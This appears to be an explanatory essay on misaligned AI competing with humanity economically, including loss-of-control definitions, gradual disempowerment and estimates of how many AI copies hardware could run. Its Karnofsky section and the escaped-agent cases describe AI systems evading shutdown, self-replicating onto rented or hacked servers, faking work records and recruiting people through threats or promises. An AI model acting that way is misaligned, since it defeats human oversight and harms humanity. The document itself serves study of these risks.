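# Misaligned AI as a competitor to humanity in research and the economy

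## What it means for AI to compete with humanity, and how that differs from losing control of it

One worry about AI is that systems with goals of their own might become competitors to humanity, doing research, running firms and building machines so much faster or more cheaply than people that human institutions could not keep up. People would then lose their place in the world by falling behind, without any machine having to break out of a laboratory or attack anyone. A better-known worry is that people lose control of a particular AI system and cannot stop the harm it does. The two could happen together, and either could lead to the other, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

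People who have studied the question disagree about how likely such a competition is and how it would end. Some expect a large population of fast AI systems to overtake humanity quickly. Others expect the human share of a growing economy to shrink over a long period, or humans and AI systems to trade under shared laws, or human institutions to adapt and remain competitive. Most of the disagreement is over how fast research could go once AI does it, how fast an automated industry could grow, and whether AI systems could ever compete for themselves rather than work for their owners.

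### The terms of the argument

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the usual example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

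"Goal" in this sense describes behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way a corporation can "want" to maximise shareholder value without having any feelings. It is less clear whose intentions an AI must follow to count as aligned. The 2026 survey allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A system that makes its owner rich, as the owner intended, but by means most people would object to, is aligned with its owner's intentions but not with society's.

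An AI competitor is an AI system, or a population of them, that gains resources, output or discoveries for ends other than human ones. A trading program that pays its profits into a bank's account is a tool, but the same program, with the same skill, would be a competitor if it spent the profits on renting more computers to run copies of itself for no client. A misaligned AI is not necessarily a competitor. For example, the agent that missed the coin was not competing with anyone.

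Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, but the useful one for this argument is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Staff at an insurance office, for example, assess claims, write letters, train newcomers and deal with cases that fit no category. A chess program could do none of this. A system that could do all of it for ten times the payroll would not count either, because no employer would replace staff with something more expensive.

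The remaining terms describe growth. The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double. Growth is exponential when the doubling time T stays constant, so a quantity that starts at x reaches x · 2^(t/T) after time t. The length of task that AI agents can complete by themselves has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, it would double twelve times in seven years, growing about four-thousandfold. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time itself gets shorter. METR, an organisation that measures these task lengths, gave a doubling time of only 89 days for the period since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). This may be superexponential growth or a switch from one steady rate to a faster one. Superexponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. Suppose a group of factories doubles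 its output in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, and so on. The intervals add up to 24 months, so the output would become infinite after two years. No physical process can do that, so every superexponential curve must flatten somewhere, though people dispute how far it gets first.

In a competition, the gap between two growth rates matters more than either rate. As a made-up example, suppose that AI-run businesses make up 1% of an economy and double in size every year, while the human-run remainder grows by 3% a year. The AI-run part passes half of the total after about seven years and makes up nearly 90% after ten, by which time the human-run part has grown by a third. Everyone in the human-run part may be richer than before, but they have still lost influence to the extent that it depends on relative wealth, as it does when people bid for land or lobby a parliament.

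### Where the idea comes from

The idea of machines as rivals is much older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler noted that machines were developing far faster than animals and plants ever had, and asked where this would end. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts his answer, that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". It is uncertain how seriously he meant this. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, but told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that its chapter on machines only aimed to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that Alan Turing nevertheless cited the novel when he raised the possibility of machines taking control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people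 at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to the present argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to outdo and replace their makers through the ordinary advance of technology and culture, with no revolt, and he regarded them with some approval as humanity's offspring. His forecast hardly depends on whether people can keep the machines under control, which was the condition Good set.

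### What "loss of control" means

Official definitions have followed Good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines control narrowly, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as a hypothetical future in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

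Bengio and colleagues describe two forms of losing control of AI. In the active form, AI systems undermine control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The argument for expecting this from a misaligned system is that most goals are easier to reach if no overseer can interfere. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent its owner from switching it off because, as one researcher they quote puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Mathematical models give this argument some support, but Bengio and colleagues caution that such models allow only limited conclusions about real systems.

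In the passive form of losing control, people hand over important decisions without a struggle. The systems may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or people may trust them enough to stop overseeing them. Studies of "automation bias" offer some support for this possibility, as they have found many cases of people relying complacently on automated recommendations. A company or government may also delegate more than it would otherwise choose to because a competitor is doing so.

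The 2026 edition changed the definition in two respects. Loss of control now means that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas the earlier definition depended on whether anyone could see a way to regain it. The passive form has also moved from the main text to a footnote, which refers the reader to a chapter on human autonomy. The active form remains in the main text, with three conditions: systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

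Other documents from 2026 define loss of control in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording and counts both forms as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, but surveys evidence only on power-seeking systems whose escape nobody intended. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the newer official wording because that wording restricts emergency planning to catastrophic cases. Its worst cases, in which regaining control is impossible, include outcomes short of extinction, such as the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. People who worry about competition have much the same outcome in mind.

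Chin and colleagues object to the whole approach because, they argue, writers on the subject discuss the loss of control at length without establishing what control is. Most of these writers mean control *of the AI*, when people ultimately care about something else, such as a reliable supply of food. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook. They therefore define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the capacity to choose and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough resources and flexibility to deal with disturbances; and subordinates whose goals fit the overall one. A person, an organisation or humanity as a whole can lose control in this sense, even if no AI gains control of anything. For example, a court that has to sift a flood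 of AI-generated false evidence can no longer do its job. On this view, one should focus more on what humans can no longer do than on what the AI can do.

Under this redefinition, even missing a train is a loss of control, as Chin and colleagues accept. The term therefore no longer singles out the dangerous cases, and they have to rely on a further distinction between failures that people can recover from and failures that they cannot. The definition also doesn't capture a fall in people's share on its own, because people who have grown used to less might set themselves modest goals and achieve them very reliably. But anyone using the definition has to say who has lost control and at what level, and much of the confusion between control and competition comes from leaving that out.

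### Two questions and four cases

It helps to separate two questions. The first is whether operators still control each system, in the narrow sense that they can oversee, correct and halt it. The second is whether humans as a group keep their share of resources and decisions. Their share of decisions is the proportion of choices about what gets built, funded or forbidden that people actually make, and it is harder to measure than a share of income. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four possible combinations.

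| | Humans keep their share | Humans lose their share |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators control each system** | A customer-service assistant whose role the company can cut back | Obedient AI-run firms that displace human-run firms |
| **Operators have lost control of some systems** | A rogue agent that escapes and gains nothing | Escaped systems that earn money, buy hardware and multiply |

The payments company Klarna is a real case in which people kept both control of AI and their share of the economy. Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, which handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month and, by the company's account, did the work of 700 people. According to Chin and colleagues, service in the more difficult cases then deteriorated badly, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.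 By their definition, Klarna had lost some control because it could no longer reliably satisfy its customers. It had not lost control in the narrow sense, since its managers could reduce the assistant's role when they chose to and there were still people to hire.

Humans could keep control of AI and still lose their share of the economy. Suppose the owner of a haulage company hands its management to AI systems, which set prices, plan routes, buy lorries and bargain with suppliers at all hours, exactly as she asks. Hauliers with human managers lose their customers and close, and the surviving owners all run their companies the same way. Each owner can switch her systems off, but she would lose her contracts to the others within the week. To stay in business, she has to put nearly all her earnings back into vehicles and computing. The drivers and managers have already gone, and her own role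 shrinks to approving what the systems propose, even though none of them has ever disobeyed her. Such an erosion of human influence across the economy, culture and the state is called gradual disempowerment.

At first the profits go to a human owner, so the case is one of inequality among people. Humans in general lose only to the extent that owners can no longer spend the money on what they want, or no longer really make the decisions that are formally theirs. The haulage systems work toward their owner's goals, so by the strict definition they are not AI competitors. But they produce much the same result if competition leaves her no room to pursue any goal except growth.

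Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server where its developer cannot find it. To keep the server, it has to pay through an account that requires proof of identity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which models could not reliably get past such checks, although in one laboratory study a model did copy to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. The escaped agent runs until the money stops. Its developer has lost control of it, but humanity's share of the world's resources has not changed. (The closest real event is the break-in at another company's servers in the summer of 2026 by agents that OpenAI was testing.) An agent can still do harm without gaining anything. One that brought down a power grid would acquire no resources by doing so, and measuring only humanity's share would miss the damage.

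In the remaining case, humans lose control of AI systems and the systems also compete with them. A group of escaped systems does paid work online under false names and uses the income to rent more computing. It runs more copies of itself there and has some of them improve the others. If the group starts with a million dollars and doubles its holdings every year, it has eight million after three years, which is still on the scale of ordinary crime, and about a trillion after twenty. The group is then an AI competitor in the full sense, and someone worried about control and someone worried about competition would be describing the same event.

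### How the two accounts come apart in practice

Someone worried about losing control of AI examines individual systems. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that involves one system and one operator: the system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can neither prevent unintended outcomes nor return it to an earlier safe state. An inspector can test for that. In the haulage trade, every system in every company would pass the test, because the problem there lies only in the systems' combined effect. This makes competition easy to overlook in official surveys. The 2026 safety report covers loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy in separate chapters, so a reader interested in competition has to draw on all three.

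Active loss of control can be roughly dated to an event, such as an agent copying itself or disabling a monitor. The boundary is blurred. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree, where the older view saw a threshold with a system either under human control or not, and the think tank grades its warnings from 0 to 5. Even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies, but there is still an event that investigators can go back to. A gradual fall in humanity's share has no such event. In the arithmetic above, the AI-run part of the economy passed one half in about the seventh year, and nothing in particular happened on that day. If there is a point of failure, it is the one beyond which people could not win their share back without giving up more than they could bear. The phrase "extremely costly" in the newer official definition fits this fairly well,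 though it is hard to see how anyone would recognise the point before passing it.

The 2026 safety report lists some of the capabilities that would matter for loss of control: acting autonomously over long periods, deception, inferring what people believe, awareness of being tested, evading oversight, persuasion and self-replication. Most of these are skills for dealing with an opponent, whereas a competitor needs to be productive. A system could undersell every human firm in its trade even if it were very bad at deception, and skill at hacking might not enable a system to run a profitable business. Some capabilities matter for both. The 2025 edition also included AI development and general research among the capabilities that could enable a system to undermine control, although the shorter 2026 table omits them.

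*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a large collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor", so that economic power comes to depend on how good the systems are and how many chips there are to run them. The paper is about rivalry between states, but the same mechanism would serve any competitor, since whoever can buy workers does not have to wait for a population to grow up. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists think that wages and employment could fall substantially if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks, while others predict modest effects. In the early evidence it reports, studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but other studies found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The report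 also concluded that, as of February 2026, AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, partly because agents still failed at longer tasks. The employment studies and the conclusion about control are both limited evidence about future systems, and the latter predates the break-in of summer 2026.

The remedies for a loss of control act on the AI system or its surroundings. Developers can train it in more varied situations, inspect its internal workings, monitor its written reasoning, set other AI systems to watch it, and limit what it has access to. None of this would raise the human share in the haulage example. Measures that might do so act on the economy, such as slowing deployment to give workers time to adapt, or favouring AI that creates new work for people. Chin and colleagues add measures for institutions. An organisation should promote AI systems step by step,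 as it would an employee, keep the means to demote them, and let them advise on its highest goals but not set them. Governments might also place obligations on AI companies in proportion to their importance, much as regulators require extra capital of the largest banks. The advice about demotion suits a company in Klarna's position. It is less useful to the haulier, who would be stepping back alone while her rivals carried on. Any effective remedy for her would have to bind the whole trade at once.

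### Would obedience remove the danger?

If every AI system obeyed its operator, active loss of control would almost disappear, because an obedient system does not resist correction. But an operator could still order a capable system to resist all interference and ignore any later request, and if the system obeyed, no one could control it any longer. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this as a real if little-studied possibility, and quotes a founding figure of machine learning who holds that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Passive loss of control would also remain, because it happens when the operator stops giving meaningful instructions, and following instructions does not solve that problem.

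Whether obedient AI would remove the threat of competition depends on the kind of competition. AI systems that accumulate wealth for themselves would no longer be a threat, since an obedient system hands over what it earns. The haulage case would remain, and universal obedience might even speed it up, because an owner who could trust her systems completely would have less reason to have people run any part of the business. So a person can believe that researchers will solve the technical problem of alignment and still worry about competition. Someone could also consistently doubt that they will solve it without worrying about competition. Chin and colleagues argue that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The disobedient agent stranded on its rented server without money is at least a small example of how that could happen.

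### Where they overlap

To compete for itself, an AI system has to keep what it gains for long enough to use it. While an operator can empty its account, take back the servers or switch it off, whatever it earns is in effect the operator's. An AI system can therefore be a competitor in the strict sense only if control over it has lapsed or someone has given it up. Escape is only one way this could happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also mentions people who deliberately release highly agentic systems, and a legislature could in principle allow AI systems to own property, which would free the competitor without any breach. The operator might also keep every power to intervene but never use it, which is the passive form of loss of control.

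This makes some safeguards useful against both dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a system's permissions, including whether it may start financial transactions and open accounts, among the features of a deployment that bear on loss of control. A bank that verifies its customers' identities hinders a rogue agent and also limits what an AI competitor could accumulate. These checks would not stop the obedient haulage company, because its owner can sign the forms.

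Competition also weakens control. Firms in a race have reason to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow, and as AI systems run more of an economy, using the control that remains does more harm. Suppose AI-run firms supplied most of a country's food, and the government could still halt all of them by a known procedure, but doing so would cause a famine. That government has a clear path to regaining control under the 2025 wording but has arguably lost control under the 2026 wording, even though no system has ever refused an order.

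## The view that a large, fast population of AIs would overtake humanity

Some people who expect AI to outcompete humanity think it could happen within a few years of the first human-level system, because software is easy to copy. The owner of a working AI system can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. On this view, AI systems could overtake people without being much cleverer, as long as there were enough of them and they worked fast enough.

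### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any current group or system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

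These advantages suit different kinds of work. A fast mind can finish a long chain of reasoning quickly, but it still has to wait for a crop to ripen or a ship to arrive. A large group does best on work that divides into parts, such as checking a million contracts. Some problems may be solvable only by a mind of higher quality, since no number of chimpanzees would prove a theorem. Bostrom thought a machine with any one of the three advantages could in time develop the other two. He also thought the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination.

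Quality is hard to measure, so most quantitative work on AI populations concerns speed and number, which both depend on hardware that people can count.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs might be able to defeat humanity through numbers alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he first recounts the older case, in which an AI with what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers" hacks, manipulates and invents its way to dominance. Readers who doubt that anything could be so much cleverer than a person tend to find this unconvincing, so Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are about as capable as humans. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, leaving their reasons to other posts.

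In his example, the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He takes his estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power such a system would need. Developing the system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever had enough computers to create it could use them to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

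Each copy of an AI might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so the copies can earn money to buy hardware for more copies. They can also research how to run AI systems on less computing power, which would fit more copies on their existing hardware. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to a population of billions and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

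Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to get around this by acquiring an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can operate safely. They might use threats, or sincere promises of better treatment later, to recruit people who would rent servers in their own names. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake evidence that they were working hard for the company. From such a base they could make money, build factories and robots, design weapons and break into other computers, until they were strong enough for AI systems elsewhere to join them openly. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which the rebels mostly avoid doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. He expects some warning signs, but thinks there may be too little time to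 act on them.

He also thinks that keeping human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger, because any system that escaped could multiply on rented or hacked servers. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky means defeat literally: humans could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He explicitly sets aside subtler harms such as manipulation. In his argument, the AI systems first outgrow humanity in numbers and wealth, as a successful rival firm or country might, and then use what they have gained to overpower it. Someone could accept that AIs would outgrow humanity but reject the claim that they would then overpower it. A population that produced more than humanity would have the means to arm itself, but whether it would do so depends on its goals and on how well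 its members coordinated, both of which Karnofsky assumes.

In reply to the usual objection that software has no body, Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though none of the attackers would be physically present on Earth. They could still hire people, operate machines remotely and pay for things.

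### The copy count

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million comes from one division. His footnotes put the cost of training the system at 10^30 operations (single arithmetical steps on a chip), and the cost of running one copy at 10^14 operations a second. So the computing that went into training could run one copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 320 million years of running time, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is enough to run 300 million copies for one year.

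According to the same footnotes, Karnofsky assumes that running the system takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times the computing she centrally expects to be available in 2036. Each assumption makes the count ten times larger, so using her central figures for both would give about 3 million copy-years. But by her estimates, a system that took only 10^29 operations to train would be less likely to reach human level. Karnofsky chose his inputs to describe an early arrival, and says that the central assumptions in Cotra's report would give a larger count.

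A copy-year, like a person-year, is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long the training took. If the developer spread the 10^30 operations over a year, the same machines could run 320 million copies at once. Finishing the training in 100 days would take machines 3.65 times as powerful, which could run almost 1.2 billion copies.

The result also depends on training taking far more computation than running, and for real models the gap has been smaller. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated in 2023 that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words a second. That is a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Davidson expected the number to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He assumed that each model would be ten times the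 size of the last and learn from ten times as much data, so it would take a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run.

### Later estimates

More recent estimates start from the chips that companies make and buy. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. He gave the leading company 15 to 20% of this and assumed that it would use 6% of its share, or about a million H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers. His summary estimates that this would be enough to run about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. His more detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens a second,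 or about 32 times human speed. A token is the unit of text that a language model handles, about three quarters of an English word. The total output in the table is well under half of that in the summary.

Dean's hardware projection has held up so far. He expected a cumulative stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then. The number of copies is more speculative because it relies on the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems do so much research that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. If the model did not shrink, the same hardware would run far fewer copies, or run them more slowly.

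In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers' output OpenAI could match with its existing hardware, on tasks that AI could already do. It first estimated OpenAI's daily token output. OpenAI seemed to have about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, and the number of ChatGPT messages suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch AI used 19 trillion. It then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a person's day of work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Alternatively, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work.

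The first method alone would give 80 million workers. Epoch AI does not use this figure on its own, because a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a "token" of human thought. The second method gives 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gives the headline figure of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The same post estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which allows a check on Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second for running an AI. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or about eight a second, GPT-5 would use roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second to match that pace. Karnofsky's figure is at least twenty times as high. Running an AI has turned out to take less computation than he assumed, though GPT-5 could not do everything a human remote worker can do, and a system that could might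 need more.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's hardware could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each AI chip, limits chip production, so they used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, manufacturers could make. They then multiplied this by the number of agents one chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes that number as an upper bound.

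These four estimates use different units but can be roughly converted into full-time workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as an employee, and one that thinks 50 times as fast does 50 times as much thinking in each hour. The October 2025 estimate is already in workers.

| Estimate | Hardware counted | Copies at once | Equivalent in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
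| Karnofsky | What trained the first human-level AI, around 2036 | 320 million, if training took a year | 1.3 billion |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's, end of 2027 | 0.6 to 1 million, at 32 to 50 times human speed | 80 to 210 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | What OpenAI used to run its models | Not given | 7 million |
| Li and Bye | The world's, from memory shipped 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million, on the most capable models | 140 to 700 million |

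Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of hardware and date. Only the October 2025 estimate adjusts for the extra "thinking" an AI needs to finish the same task as a person. In the other three rows, an hour of AI thinking counts as an hour of human thinking, so those figures are best read as the size of the workforce if each copy were as good as a person.

The potential number of AIs is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. However, Li's index measures theoretical capacity. In a test with a real model, the GB300 chip produced about half the predicted output, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Совокупная мощность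 ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the latest chip generation brought an eightfold gain per chip and it expects the next to bring only about a 2.2-fold gain.

### Is a running copy a worker?

These counts would mean much less if the copies could do only part of a job. Suppose an AI can do nine tenths of an audit but cannot tell when a client is lying. An accounting firm with a thousand copies would finish nine tenths of each audit quickly, then have to wait for its human auditors to do the rest, and having a million copies would not shorten that wait. Epoch AI makes the same point about its count of 7 million, since there are many tasks that current systems cannot do however much computing they use. People do already hand individual tasks to AI. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one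 in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

This objection doesn't refute Karnofsky, who is talking about systems that can do everything a remote worker can, but it does mean that today's counts are little help in predicting when his scenario could begin. Karnofsky also imagined that a single human-level system would appear first and then multiply, but there is already a large population of agents that fall short of human level. If one company's model improved enough to do whole jobs, the company could put it into millions of sessions as fast as it can update its software. AIs could then overtake humanity faster than Karnofsky described, because the hardware and the customers would already be in place. But people would also have had years of practice at supervising agents and noticing when they misbehave.

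Tokens are a poor measure of work, too. By the October 2025 estimate, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in an hour, and GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person for the same software task, but far fewer for translation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from prompts the system has already processed and stored. Rereading these tokens costs much less than processing them afresh, but they still take up memory. Counting them all as thought would greatly overestimate the number of workers.

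Even a large error of this kind might not matter for long. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would make up for a tenfold overcount in about eighteen months. Cost is falling even faster than capacity is growing, with Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Someone who believes that the AI population will soon be enormous can therefore accept most of these corrections and expect it to happen a year or two later. Missing abilities are a more serious problem for the argument, because making a copy cheaper does not enable it to do a task it cannot do at all.

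### Speed against number

The speed and number of the AIs Bostrom describes are limited by the same chips. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes the same time whether it is serving one copy or a hundred. Copies served together share each read, so total output rises, but each copy runs more slowly.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how the number of users affects the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. In a simplified calculation with fairly short prompts, a response of 1,000 tokens takes about 0.87 seconds plus half a millisecond for every user on the rack. A lone user would get about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 users, each gets about 770 and the rack produces about 670,000 in total. Beyond that point the chips are doing arithmetic as fast as they can, so doubling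 the number of users to 1,740 halves each one's speed and adds nothing to the total. Prompts of 25,000 tokens lower the limit from about 870 users to 130, and agents often use far longer prompts.

Dean gives a starker example, in which 1,000 specialised chips run a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times as fast cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440 and the total output by 93%. It is therefore a mistake to multiply the largest population estimate by the highest speed. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Whether a company could run that many copies at that speed depends on how much hardware it has and how large the model is.

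Prompt length changes the count even more. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from this model with short prompts, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. If every copy had to run at 35 tokens a second or faster, about four times the pace of human thought, the chips could run up to 570 million copies with short prompts and up to 14 million with the long ones.

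Measurements on real machines vary just as widely. NVIDIA reports that, in a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, one GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents at a set minimum speed, while one of its older H200 chips can serve only 1.4. That is a 41-fold improvement, compared with an eightfold one in Li's index. However, NVIDIA sells the chips, and an older chip that can barely reach the minimum speed will score very badly on such a test. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.9 billion agents in the upper-bound estimate would need about 33 million GB300s. If Li and Bye had roughly that hardware in mind, their 33 to 171 million agents on the best models would come to between one and five per chip. The number of AI competitors would therefore depend heavily on whether they needed the best models or could use cheap ones.

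A defender of the argument can reply that being able to choose between more copies and faster ones is itself an advantage. A human workforce cannot shrink to a tenth of its size for a week in exchange for thinking ten times as fast. An AI population could run a few very fast copies on a problem whose steps must be done in order, then switch to many slower copies to act on the answer. A hundred times as many researchers might not get research done anywhere near a hundred times as fast, but that is a separate issue, and it applies to AI researchers as much as human ones.

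### Who uses the hardware

The world's hardware belongs to many owners, who already use it for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%, and the total was probably still under half with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, and uses such as choosing which posts to show on social media. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could presumably refuse to renew the contracts.

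This reduces the number of agents that any one company could run. In October 2025, OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. A company that had OpenAI's share of the world's hardware and divided it the same way could run only about 2 to 9 million of the 33 to 171 million agents. To run more, it would have to stop training new models or take capacity away from paying customers, who fund the company.

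This doesn't undermine Karnofsky's first step, because he counts only the computers that trained the system. Growing to billions of copies would require other people's hardware, which he says the copies would earn the money to rent. There are already signs that computing goes to whoever can pay. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers started with a fifth of the world's computing and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. It offers this as an illustration, because sustaining such growth would require spending that only a transformed economy could support.

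However, the copies would face strong competition for chips. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold. A group of AI systems that tried to rent a tenth of the world's chips would be bidding against every company that wanted to use AI itself, and the chips' owners would want to know who was renting them. The copies would also compete with each other for work. Li and Bye calculate that if just a fifth of the projected hardware served paying customers at current prices, the AI companies would need revenues of $2.6 to 5.3 trillion a year. Even if their revenues keep growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand fell short, the price of an hour of AI work would drop,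 and a copy could not count on earning what a human trader or engineer earns today.

Each additional copy of an AI system adds to the AI population's wealth as long as it earns more than its hardware costs, and the margin is wide at present. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. Competition would narrow that margin, but the AI systems could stay profitable at wages too low for a human to live on.

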